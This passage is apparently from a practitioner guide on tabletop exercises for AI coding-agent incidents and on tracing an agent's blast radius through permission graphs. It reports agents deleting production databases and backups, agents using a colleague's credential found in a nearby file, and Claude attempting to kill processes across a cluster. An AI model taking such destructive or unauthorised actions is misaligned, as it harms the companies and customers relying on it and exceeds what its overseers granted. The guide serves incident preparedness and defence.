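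Some of the entries are wrong or one-sided. The study still described some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost a month after Railway and Crane had both announced the recovery. It also repeats the report of two AWS outages without mentioning Amazon's denial. These are two of its best-known cases, and the obscure ones, many of them apparently single complaints on GitHub, deserve at least as much caution.

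Cyera also has a product to sell. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series of posts written for the launch of Agent Guardian, which is meant to address the problem the post describes. Cyera therefore benefits from defining incidents broadly and counting many of them. This doesn't make the cases false, and the collection is a good source of scenario ideas, but it is a poor basis for telling a board how likely an incident is.

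RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news item, attributes to Cyera an estimate that requiring human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. Confirmation might have prevented the PocketOS incident, where no person saw the request before Railway carried it out, but it probably would not have prevented the DataTalks.Club incident, where a person saw the command and thought it was safe.

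### What public cases cannot show

Public reports count incidents but not the tasks that went well, so readers can't calculate an incident rate from them. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They connect the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. However, more use could produce more incidents even if each task had become safer. Press attention probably also led more people to report incidents.

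Surveys only partly solve this. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* covers research by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security, in which 65% of organisations had at least one incident caused by AI agents within a year. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports the same percentage from a different survey with a different question. In these figures, a company with one incident in a million tasks counts the same as a company with one every week. Acting out of scope can also be much less serious than deleting a database.

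Near misses rarely become public. Grigorev stopped the first Terraform run before it could do more than create duplicates, and readers know about it only because the same evening ended in a deletion. If he had kept the old state file off the new machine, he probably would not have published an account. A team may therefore find better scenarios in its own list of commands cancelled in time than in the news.

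Large organisations are also likely to be underrepresented. A founder can post about a disaster the next day, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. The AWS interruption became public because employees spoke to a newspaper. So most of the detailed cases involve one person or a small company, with no separate operations team and few layers of approval. A bank that uses one of these cases as a scenario should add its own approval layers and ask which of them would have stopped the agent.

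The people who describe an incident's cause usually have a stake in the explanation. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with an overly powerful token, Prisma blamed database tools, and Amazon blamed its access settings. Each points to a real condition of its incident, but they tend to differ on which condition they call the cause. Participants in an exercise should therefore record all the conditions and ask who can change each one.

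An agent's confession is weaker evidence than any of these statements. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed rules it had broken, including one against guessing. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be sceptical of details that came from the chatbot. A model generates such an answer, like any other text, from the conversation so far and the new question. The conversation contains the commands, so the answer can describe them accurately, but it contains no dependable record of why the model chose them. A question that assumes fault also makes an apology more likely. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, which may be true or may be the most plausible explanation to write afterwards. Railway's record of the request, with its time, token and target, would be much better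 evidence.

Errors also persist in retellings. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, still describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used an AWS key, but it was a Railway token. A facilitator who bases a scenario on accounts like these could send participants to investigate the wrong provider.

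### The pattern to copy

These incidents usually begin with ordinary work and a small obstacle, such as a failed login or a missing file. The agent tries to fix the problem by deleting or rebuilding something. It already has the access it needs, or finds it nearby, because someone earlier chose a convenient token or a shared setup. The agent is also mistaken about what it is changing. At PocketOS it apparently thought it was changing a staging volume, at DataTalks.Club a set of duplicates, and on the Supabase website a disposable database. Because the request is valid, the service carries it out at once.

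A scenario writer should keep that sequence and replace the details with the company's own. The token should be a real one from the team's files, with its actual permissions. If the scenario gives the agent an invented administrator password, participants can dismiss the result as impossible, and they learn nothing about the permissions they have granted.

The exercise can open with a complaint, such as one from a customer who cannot find a booking. Participants can then receive the agent's explanation, which is confident but partly wrong, and the provider's log only if somebody asks for it. If they act on the explanation without requesting the log, their procedure has a weakness.

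The backup needs the most thought. In both the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, the copies the customer expected to use were gone or not visible, and the provider turned out to have another, which neither customer could have counted on. The facilitator should therefore run the recovery twice, once with a provider that finds a hidden copy after a day and once with a provider that finds nothing. In the second version, the team has to work out which records it could rebuild from payments, emails and other systems, and who would do that work while customers wait.

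## What a tabletop exercise is and what it has been shown to do

*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) defines a tabletop exercise as a discussion in which a facilitator presents a scenario and asks staff about their roles and responses, without anyone deploying equipment. NIST published the guide as Special Publication 800-84 and has not revised it since.

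Grance and colleagues use the word "test" only for an event that measures whether a system works. A tabletop exercise can also produce numbers, but they are estimates. If a participant says the database would be back in two hours, someone would have to restore it and time the restoration to check.

### Similar activities

FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a short guide from the US emergency management agency, separates discussion-based exercises from those in which people act. The table applies the guide's main terms to one event, an agent deleting a database, and adds the restore drill and the adversarial test. The findings in the last column are invented examples.

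| Activity | What people do | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to an overview of plans and procedures | Half the staff did not know a recovery plan existed |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their responses to a scenario | Two people each thought the other could restore the database |
| Game | Make decisions, often in competing teams, under rules that determine the consequences | A team sends its only database engineer to answer customers |
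| Drill | Carry out one procedure under supervision | The engineer on call needs 20 minutes to find out how to revoke a token |
| Functional exercise | Do their usual jobs in a simulated environment, in real time | A manager misses the one alert that mattered |
| Restore drill | Restore a real backup and time it | The restoration takes five hours, and two tables fail their checks |
| Adversarial test | Attack the controls, or put hazards in an agent's way | The agent's token deletes a decoy volume that it should not reach |

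A restore drill counts as a drill under FEMA's definitions and as a test under Grance and colleagues'. The benchmarks described earlier are adversarial tests of models, whereas a company would run its own adversarial tests on its tokens and sandboxes.

FEMA also distinguishes basic tabletops, where the scenario stays the same throughout, from advanced ones, where new messages change it. An agent incident usually needs the advanced kind, because the first explanation of the damage may well be wrong. Organisations use these names loosely. Grance and colleagues note that some people call any discussion-based exercise a tabletop, so anyone who reads that "tabletops work" should check what the participants did.

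### The parts of an exercise

Preparation starts with setting objectives that the facilitator can check at the end. An example is "List every database that the staging token can delete, and estimate how long each would take to restore". "Improve our readiness for AI incidents" is too vague to check. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends choosing an evaluation method that fits the exercise's purpose. Its advice draws on 15 studies, only six of which gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria, so it is closer to practitioners' experience than to experimental evidence.

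Participants normally play themselves, but the facilitator's role varies. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie ran 31 exercises with US health departments from 2003 to 2006 (*Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, 2007). In some, the facilitator introduced the scenario and then mostly left participants to discuss it, while in others the facilitator led the discussion and asked specific questions. A facilitator who leads the discussion probably suits an exercise that has to produce estimates, because a group left alone can spend its time on the press statement and never discuss the backups.

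The facilitator also delivers the injects. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) suggests forms such as an email or a news article. An evaluator records the discussion without taking part. For each estimate, the evaluator should write down the figure, who gave it and the assumptions needed to check it later, for example "two hours, if last night's backup finished".

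A debriefing, often called a hot wash, follows the exercise immediately, while people still remember why they made their decisions. It needs a fixed place in the schedule. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, found that participants consistently wanted more time for it than they got. The after-action report then sets out the findings and suggested improvements, and each improvement should have an owner and a due date.

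### Who has to attend

An ordinary IT exercise might manage with the operations team and a manager. When the scenario involves a coding agent, the relevant knowledge is usually spread across more people:

- The developer who was using the agent knows what they asked for and which approval settings were on.
- The platform owner, who runs the repositories and the pipeline, knows what happens after a merge and how to stop it.
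- The holder of the cloud credentials can look up what a token allows, and can revoke it.
- The backup owner knows where the copies are and which accounts can delete them.
- A legal adviser knows whether a contract or a law requires the company to notify anyone, and how soon.
- Someone who deals with customers knows what they would notice first, and what the company could honestly tell them while the extent of the loss is still unclear.

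If one of these people is missing, the others will tend to guess at what that person would have known. Those who attend can also be wrong, as Crane was about the PocketOS token, so the credential holder should bring the provider's own list of each token's rights.

In a small company, one person may fill four of these roles, and an exercise can reveal this before a real incident does. Participants in the health department exercises realised that they had probably counted some nurses and security officers twice, because those people worked at several institutions. A software team makes the same mistake if it plans for one engineer to revoke tokens, restore the database and phone the hosting company in the same hour.

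Given how much PocketOS and DataTalks.Club depended on their providers, somebody should also play the hosting company, and should sometimes not answer.

### What CISA's exercise covers and what to add

In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts attended the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft building in Virginia. The scenario's modules cover a spam filter whose training data an attacker has poisoned, and the download of a malicious model.

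The discussion concentrated on sharing information. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists objectives such as finding opportunities to share information about incidents and examining how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages. This is a sensible emphasis when an outside attacker may be about to hit other organisations with the same method. But when an agent deletes its own company's database, there may be no attacker to warn anyone about, and the request may have used a perfectly valid token. A team that borrows CISA's format would need to add questions like these:

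- Which credential did the agent use, and what else could it have changed with it?
- Is the agent still running, and do other agents hold the same credential?
- Would revoking the credential also stop something that customers need?
- Which copies of the data could the agent not have deleted, and how old is the newest one?
- How does the agent's account of events compare with the service's own log?
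- How would staff rebuild the records created since the last usable copy?
- Which of the agent's permissions did its task actually require?

The last question matters most here, and it has no real equivalent for the spam filter. Unlike an attacker's access, which is always unwanted, the agent's access was granted by the company, presumably for a reason, and a participant may want to keep it.

Later official material comes closer to covering agents but supplies no scenario of this kind. CISA's second exercise tested a draft playbook for AI incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, but the agency's page links only to the first scenario. In May 2026 CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, written with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the text published by the Australian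 Cyber Security Centre, the agencies tell organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and assess how agent risk scenarios might affect their operations, which is a good reason to hold an exercise.

CISA also offers exercise packages that organisations can adapt. Its example topics include ransomware, elections and insider threats, but not AI agents. The insider-threat package may be the best starting point, since insiders, like agents, work with valid credentials.

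SANS, a cybersecurity training company, suggests some useful questions based on a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous agent attacked a company. The company says the agent issued about 20,000 commands over four days. The system detected the attack, but its alerts had the wrong severity and arrived on a weekend, so it never paged anyone on call. SANS suggests asking whether the limits on agents' privileges actually constrain them, and when the team last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper". It also suggests rehearsing two serious incidents in one week. SANS sells courses matched to these questions. The agent in this incident was an attacker rather than a company's own assistant, but the questions about credentials and alerts apply to both.

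### What researchers have measured

Researchers often sort the effects of training into four levels: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and whether their organisation got better results. Organisations mainly want the last two, which are also the hardest to study because major emergencies are rare.

*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of exercises that prepare ambulance crews and other responders for disasters with many casualties. Ten measured participants' reactions, ten measured learning, and eight scored performance during the exercise. Only two examined later behaviour, and three examined results. The only randomised trial involved 83 paramedic students and followed up after one week.

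One of the two behaviour studies recorded participants taking on new roles, such as departmental preparedness coordinator. That is a real change in behaviour, but it doesn't show how they would handle an emergency. The other, *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020), studied health workers after the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017.

Two months before the Manchester bombing, the region's health services held two exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, most of them commanders. In Exercise Socrates, staff distributed and managed 187 simulated casualties in real time. Skryabina and colleagues later collected 86 survey replies, 79 of them from people who had responded to the attack, and interviewed 21 people.

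The 36 respondents who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training higher on average than the 50 who had not (3.61 against 3.06, p = 0.001). The two groups did not differ significantly on 17 other measures, including clarity of roles and how well they thought they had performed. Some interviewees reported that colleagues who had taken part helped those who had not, which could hide part of the benefit. Another possibility is that the exercises improved confidence more than performance.

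When asked directly, 24 of the 28 people who had attended Socrates (86%) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who had attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise. The comparison is rough because eight people attended both, and Elsa mainly trained commanders, while most survey respondents had hands-on roles. It still suggests that people gained more from carrying out a response than from discussing one.

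Prashanth and colleagues nevertheless include this study in their review of tabletops, and they list the scenario from Socrates for it. Half of their evidence on later behaviour therefore comes largely from an exercise that was not a tabletop as Grance and colleagues define the term.

#### Evidence from computing

There is even less evidence from computing. Vykopal and colleagues examined 140 papers for their 2024 review and kept 14. Of the three that dealt with assessing people, one proposed a structured way to score trainees, another relied on unstructured comments from observers, and the third studied facilitators' mistakes. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, but none reported using a specific research method. This literature doesn't show whether a company's staff would handle an incident better after an exercise.

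The same research group then ran 25 exercises with 743 participants between October 2024 and March 2026, using a web platform that delivers injects and logs what teams do. The total probably counts some people more than once, because 444 of the 743 came from a course that appears to have run four exercises in each of two years. Vykopal and colleagues drew their lessons from participants' questionnaires and from focus groups with eight instructors. They reported better engagement and collaboration, but they had no comparison group, and most participants were students with no live system to protect. Their lessons are best treated as advice from experienced teachers. One lesson is that teams of three usually work best, because some members of larger teams lose focus.

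In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026), Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues used data from the same platform to study why some teams do better than others. They followed 23 teams (76 students) through five sessions. Coders rated the thinking in each team's emails on a six-step scale from remembering to creating, then compared it with the level the task required. A match scored 0, a difference of one step scored 1, and a larger difference scored 2.

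Each additional point multiplied the odds of completing the task by 0.65. For a team with a 50% chance of success, one more point would lower that chance to about 39%. But the mismatch and the level of thinking together explained only about 4% of the variation in success. Teams also got the maximum score when they sent no email, even though some tasks didn't need one. A model that used the text of the emails and the platform's logs predicted success better, ranking a completed task above an uncompleted one about 80% of the time.

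These findings only concern success inside an exercise, and the link may not be causal, but facilitators will recognise the pattern. If the objective is to find out what a token can reach, "we would check its permissions" is too general an answer, and the facilitator should ask participants to list them.

### Can a discussion produce usable estimates?

None of these studies appears to have compared participants' estimates of damage or recovery time with what happened in a later incident. The case for using a tabletop to make such estimates therefore rests on an argument, which can be set out as follows:

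1. The participants know the system well enough between them.
2. The scenario represents incidents that the organisation could really have.
3. The actions that participants describe would work.
4. Somebody acts on the findings.

If all four premises are true, the estimates should be good enough to guide decisions about permissions and backups. Any of the premises could be false, and the third is the weakest.

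#### Participants know the system

Participants often know less about their responsibilities than they think. In the exercises that Dausey and colleagues ran, participants were frequently confused about who should transport laboratory samples, and at a few sites the police were surprised to learn that it was their job.

One purpose of an exercise is to find confusion among the participants, who together know more than any one of them does. This works only if they say what they believe. If the most senior engineer begins with an estimate of "about an hour", the others may just agree. Vykopal and colleagues warn about such premature consensus and consider preventing it part of the facilitator's job.

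As a simple precaution, everyone can write down an estimate privately before the discussion starts. Suppose five people write 1, 1, 2, 2 and 12 hours. The facilitator should ask the person who wrote 12 to speak first, rather than take the average of 3.6 hours, which none of them believes. That person may be the backup owner, and know that the only independent copy is in another region and takes most of a day to transfer.

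Private estimates do not remove errors that people share. If n people's errors each have variance σ², and any two of those errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has this variance:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With five people and unrelated errors, the variance of the average estimate falls to 0.2σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because everyone learned the system from the same outdated diagram, the variance falls only to 0.84σ², so five similar answers may be hardly better than one. Checking the diagram against the cloud account would help far more than inviting a sixth person.

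#### The scenario is representative

A single scenario covers one sequence of events, and its designer may have chosen it for poor reasons. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers who relied on intuition tended to cover topics they found interesting themselves instead of gaps in the participants' knowledge. Published incidents aren't a representative sample either.

Blast radius depends on what the agent can access, so one scenario can help a team estimate it for several possible causes. A token that can delete the production database can do so whether the agent misread a request or followed planted instructions.

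Recovery time depends more on the scenario. A deletion noticed within a minute may require a different backup from a corruption that goes unnoticed for three weeks, and by then the corruption may have spread into all the recent backups. The facilitator should at least vary when the team discovers the incident.

#### The stated actions would work

Participants in a tabletop exercise can say they would restore a database without having to do it. Most of the health departments described a plan for treating extra patients at temporary sites, but in most cases the plan failed under modest questioning. One participant said they had tents and beds, but "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them".

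A tabletop exercise did expose this problem. By asking questions, participants can discover a missing person, a missing password or two steps in the wrong order, but not that a backup file is unreadable. Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier research in which practice under pressure revealed errors that discussions had missed.

The objection therefore weakens estimates of recovery time more than estimates of reach. Someone can look up a token's rights during the meeting, but nobody knows how long a restoration takes until it has been run. The evaluator should mark each figure as measured, documented or guessed, and any guess that affects an important decision should be tested in a restore drill.

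#### Somebody acts on the findings

Skryabina and colleagues note that the same lessons keep emerging from exercises and real emergencies, which suggests that organisations often don't act on them. Participants can also enjoy an exercise and leave with nothing specific to do.

Manchester shows that this is avoidable. Staff fixed some basic problems with the blood supply in the two months between the exercises and the bombing, and one interviewee said this let them concentrate on getting blood to patients that night. It probably helped that the fixes were small and that the people who found the problems could fix them themselves.

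Many corrections to an agent's permissions can be written as specific tasks that are unusually easy to verify. A vague item such as "Review agent access" could stay on a list for years. A better one is "By 15 January, the platform owner replaces the staging token with one that cannot delete volumes", which gives an owner and a date. To check it, a colleague creates a disposable volume, tries to delete it with the new token, and closes the item only if the service refuses.

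## How far an agent's actions can reach

Looking up one token's rights during an exercise often gives an incomplete answer, because one credential can lead to another. The PocketOS agent, for example, had a task in staging and found a token for the whole hosting account. Participants therefore need a way to trace everything the agent could have changed, which engineers call its blast radius. Jarmak defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before anyone has to make a new authorisation decision.

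The blast radius ends where an agent would need new authority to go further. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a grant, which passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, from an approval, in which a user or reviewer explicitly permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. If an agent can request a production deployment but a colleague has to approve each one, production is outside the blast radius unless the agent has another route to it. If a standing rule accepts every request, production is inside. Telling the agent in its prompt to leave production alone doesn't change the blast radius, because the agent still holds the same credentials.

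### Likelihood, severity and related ideas

An incident's blast radius does not depend on how likely the incident is. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had a second model continue 100 real coding sessions by writing both the user's messages and the computer's responses. In one scenario, the agent's own login fails when it tries to upload its work, and a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file. The three models they tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of every 100 runs. Some agents never found the file, so the rate among those that saw the credential was probably higher. A more careful model would use the credential less often, but the blast radius would stay the same because the credential opens the same systems whenever it is used.

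Severity is how bad a particular change would be. An agent that can wipe 200 throwaway test databases has a wider blast radius than one that can wipe only the payments database, but most companies would rather lose the test databases.

An agent's attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can get in, which is separate from its blast radius. An agent that never reads outside text gives attackers few ways in, but it can still misread a request and delete whatever its credentials allow. Microsoft draws a similar distinction between blast radius, which traces the paths leading out from an account or machine, and asset exposure, which traces the paths leading to something valuable.

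An agent's permissions determine what it can change, but the resulting faults can spread further through dependencies. If an agent deletes the login database, the shop and the mobile app stop working too, even if the agent had no permission to change them. The estimate of harm should include those failures, but the team needs a dependency map to find them. Published definitions of blast radius don't always separate permissions from dependencies. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on trust and authorisation in agents, describes blast radius using a dependency graph and also cites work that defines it as every resource a subject can access in a permission graph. The method below uses a permission graph and counts only what the agent can change.

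*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) uses the term differently again, to mean the largest distance between any two actions open to an agent. An agent with only one possible action therefore scores zero, even if that action is deleting the production database. This may be useful for measuring how varied an agent's powers are, but it wouldn't help anyone plan a recovery.

### Intended and actual reach

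An agent may be able to change more than its task requires, and the names of a product's settings are a poor guide to how much more. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and worked out which ones three coding agents could bring about under various settings. OpenCode's Plan setting stops the main agent from editing most files directly, but it allowed the same 537 outcomes as the Build setting. Under Plan, the agent could still run shell commands, which can also edit files, and pass work to other agents.

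Gemini CLI also has a Plan setting, but it removes shell access, and only 76 of the 599 outcomes remained possible. These figures measure what an agent could do, not how often it would do it. Still, a team that assumed a "Plan" setting tightly limits an agent would be roughly right about Gemini CLI but badly wrong about the other product.

### The permission graph

A permission graph is a drawing of who or what can act on what. Its nodes are identities (people, agents and service accounts), tokens and resources. An arrow, or edge, from one node to another means that whoever has the first can read, use or change the second. The blast radius of an agent *a* is then:

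B(a) = { r in R : a path leads from a to some node x, and x can change r }

R is the set of resources. The path can have zero steps, since the agent may be able to change a resource directly, but it can't include any edge that needs a person's fresh approval. I(a) is the intended reach, and the excess is everything in B(a) that is not in I(a).

Some edges can be followed only by someone who can change the node they start from. Suppose a pipeline runs whatever its build file contains, with no review. An agent that can change the build file can in effect use the pipeline's credentials, but an agent that can only read it cannot. The easiest way to show this is to draw the file as two nodes, "build file, read" and "build file, change".

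The search goes as follows:

1. Start a list with the agent on it.
2. Take an unchecked entry and write down everything that someone who has it can read, use or change without new approval. For the agent itself, this includes files, environment variables, tokens, network routes and services that will act on its behalf.
3. Look up each token's rights with the provider, because its name may be misleading.
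4. Ask whether the entry could obtain more rights, for example by taking on another role, editing an access policy or creating a new key.
5. Add anything new to the list, and return to step 2 until no unchecked entries remain.
6. Mark every resource that something on the list can change. The marked resources are the blast radius.

The search always ends because the graph has finitely many nodes and the team checks each one once. Step 4 is the easiest to forget. An agent may lack permission to delete a snapshot but be able to edit the policy that controls who can.

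### An example with five resources

A developer asks an agent to correct a help page and gives it a token for one repository. The company has five relevant resources: the repository, the staging database, the production database, the production snapshots, and an independent backup in a separate cloud account. An independent backup is a copy that no credential within the agent's reach can alter or delete. The task requires changing only the repository, so the intended reach is one of the five resources.

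The workspace also holds an old deployment script's settings file, which contains a cloud token. The search goes from the file to the token, then uses the provider's list of rights to find the databases and snapshots that the token can delete. It doesn't continue from the repository into the pipeline, because a colleague has to approve every merge.

| Resource | Route from the agent | Steps | In the blast radius? |
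|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Repository token, then repository | 2 | Yes, as intended |
| Staging database | Settings file, cloud token, then database | 3 | Yes |
| Production database | Settings file, cloud token, then database | 3 | Yes |
| Production snapshots | Settings file, cloud token, then snapshots | 3 | Yes |
| Independent backup | None, since the cloud token has no rights in the backup account | None | No |

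The actual reach is four of the five resources, and the excess is three. The list of names is more useful than the fraction, because the fraction depends on which resources the team chose to include. If the team had also listed 20 test databases in another account, the agent would have reached four of 25 resources, but the danger to customers would have been the same.

The example also shows why a team shouldn't start from the task when estimating an agent's reach. Nothing about a help page suggests the production database, and the repository token is narrow, but the agent can reach the database through a file that the developer may not know about.

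### Tools that compute reach

A small permission graph fits on a whiteboard, but a cloud account can have hundreds of identities. *TAC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automates the tracing of permissions in AWS. Its graph connects users, groups, roles and services wherever permissions can pass from one to another. The program repeatedly copies permissions along every active edge until nothing changes. It then checks whether an identity could use its permissions to activate more edges.

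One example is based on the 2019 Capital One data breach, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. In the example, the attacker controls a server whose role allows it to take on a second role, which can read the stored data. Someone who checked only the first role's direct access to storage would find nothing alarming.

Hu, Wang and colleagues identify five ways an identity can gain permissions. It can request them from the access system, get another service to grant them, join a group or role that has them, run code as another identity, or create or reset another identity's credentials. Running code as another identity is probably the easiest for a coding agent to do by accident, because editing a cloud function's code is ordinary development work and the function may have much wider permissions than the agent.

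Older tools miss some of these routes. On 500 invented AWS configurations, PMapper missed 12% of the routes to extra permissions, Pacu 20% and Cloudsplaining 26%. All three also missed the routes in two configurations from real companies, each of which contained a path of at least five steps. TAC found every route and took less than 40 seconds on the larger real configuration. It may do worse elsewhere, because only two configurations came from real companies and TAC's developers built the 500 invented ones partly from the same AWS documentation as its rules. Still, the misses show that a clean report from an older tool doesn't prove that no path exists.

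Since June 2025, AWS's IAM Access Analyzer has been able to take a list of important resources and report which users and roles inside the organisation can reach them. It evaluates several kinds of access policy together, which is hard to do by eye. The launch announcement covers storage buckets, DynamoDB tables and snapshots of relational databases. Because the tool starts from resources and works back to users and roles, a team that wants an agent's blast radius would have to look for the agent's role in the results for each resource, and would learn nothing about resources it had left off the list.

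Both TAC and the AWS tool analyse permissions inside the cloud account. Neither would detect that a settings file on a laptop contains a token for one of the account's identities, so somebody still has to search the workspace.

### Weighting the resources

A list of reachable resources treats a scratch database and a customer database alike. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, give each service a weight for the impact of losing control of it and add up the weights of everything within reach:

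weighted blast radius = Σ w(r), for every r in B(a)

Each possible compromise also has a probability over a fixed period, such as the time until someone detects it or replaces the credential. Multiplying that probability by the weighted blast radius gives the expected impact. Keeping the two numbers separate makes sense for an exercise, because the team can look up most of what a compromise could reach but can only guess at its probability.

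A team can take the weights from the 0-to-10 harm scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, scores 7. Irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. Anthropic used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so an action could score high for harm even if the user had requested it.

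Anthropic used the scale to grade sessions that had already happened, and its article describes only those three points. A team that uses the scale for planning has to choose the scores in between, which it can do by asking how hard the change is to undo, how many customers it affects and how long it might go unnoticed. The scores below are examples for the four reachable resources.

| What the agent deletes | Difficulty of undoing it | Customers affected | Time before someone notices | Score |
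|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging database | A script refills it | None | The next test run | 1 |
| Repository | Colleagues' machines hold copies | None at first | Minutes to hours | 2 |
| Snapshots alone | Nobody can recreate past dates | None at first | Possibly weeks | 4 |
| Production database alone | The newest snapshot restores most of it | All | Minutes | 7 |
| Production database and snapshots | Only the independent backup remains | All | Minutes | 8 |

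The table includes the last row because the formula can't produce it. Deleting the snapshots does little immediate harm while the database is intact, and deleting the database is recoverable while the snapshots exist. Losing both is more serious than the sum of their separate weights would indicate. Without the independent backup, the last row would deserve a 9 or 10. The scale is also only a ranking. Seven staging databases at 1 point each don't equal one production database, so the team should report the highest score and the list behind it, not a total.

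Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, offers a more explicit recipe that gives each resource a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope is the share of people and systems affected, and irreversibility accounts for how quickly the organisation needs to recover. In Muruaga's illustration, a production database gets ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which combine to give 0.88. An external email scores 0.78, above a customer's personal record at 0.72, largely because nobody can unsend it. The method's main advantage is that it makes people state their reasons. However, it has no term for time before detection, and its two decimal places suggest more precision than three rough judgements can support.

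### Hard cases

Suppose an agent can publish a new version of a package that 300 other teams install. The package is inside the blast radius, but whether those teams' machines are too depends on how they update. If each team reviews new versions first, the review is a new decision and the radius ends at the package. If their builds fetch the newest version automatically, the package's code runs with the teams' credentials without anyone making a new decision, so their machines are inside the radius. The tampered Amazon Q Developer extension reached its users in roughly this way. Taipale and Lainio's model leaves out attacks through the software supply chain. Since a publisher usually can't list every machine, the practical approach is to represent them all as a single node labelled "everyone who installs this", with a high weight.

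A secret that the agent read but never used also belongs in the graph. Everything the secret opens is inside the blast radius, because the agent could have used the secret. A separate graph should show what the agent actually did. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating break-ins, builds its graph only from recorded evidence, so an unused password would have no edge to the database it opens. Participants should draw both graphs and label them. Otherwise one person may say that the agent "reached" production, meaning that it could have, and another may start restoring a database that is intact.

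An agent that reads a secret can cause harm even if it changes nothing. Jarmak points out that anything an agent can read may leak through the model's output. Christodorescu and colleagues' 11 case studies of attacks include leaks of secrets from Devin, a coding agent, which they class partly as failures of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its task requires. A team should therefore replace an exposed password even if the logs show that nobody used it, and keep a second list of everything the agent can read.

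Shared state is easy to leave out because each user sees only their own part of it. Developers often give several agents separate worktrees, which are working folders attached to one repository. Jarmak notes that these folders share the repository's references, the names that point to its branches, so one agent can alter a branch that another depends on. Computing clusters have the same problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic reports that, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anything that several people or agents share needs its own node. So does a Terraform state file, because replacing one at DataTalks.Club changed what the next command would destroy.

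The hardest problem to find in a meeting is a boundary that everyone wrongly believes is closed. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a developer's article about destructive commands, describes a check meant to confirm that a path lies inside the project folder. One faulty version checks only whether the path begins with `/project`, so it also accepts `/project-backup`. Another can fail on a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another location, because the text of the path appears to stay inside the project while the link leads out of it. The author admits making both kinds of mistake in earlier versions. Even a correct check proves only that the target is inside the folder, which may contain work that someone needs.

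Cloud boundaries can fail in a similar way when two departments' separate systems accept login tokens from the same issuer, because anyone who controls the issuer can enter both. Taipale and Lainio had to model these paths separately because they bypass the boundaries that the rest of the calculation depends on.

Evaluators should test the edges missing from the diagram as well as those it shows. Jarmak recommends trying the forbidden change with the agent's ordinary identity and confirming that the system itself refuses it. If the agent can obtain wider rights for a particular job, the tester should also confirm that those rights allow the intended action and that related destructive actions still fail. Until someone has run these tests, the evaluator should mark the boundary as assumed.

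Test results also go out of date. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) gives an invented but believable example in which a company replaces its workspace-wide credentials with narrower ones for each task. Several releases later, an agent working from an old branch adds a connection to another service and reuses the old workspace token. The tests pass because their simulated service accepts every request, and the agent's reach has grown without anyone deciding it should. A team should repeat the search whenever a role, a token or a tool changes.

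### When the answer seems to be "everything"

The worst case is often smaller than "everything", so an estimate of blast radius is useful even though participants may object that it tells them nothing. In the example, the cloud token seems to give access to everything, but checking the backup account shows that it doesn't. If an agent can reach everything, that is an important finding, and the company should want to know which file or token makes this possible.

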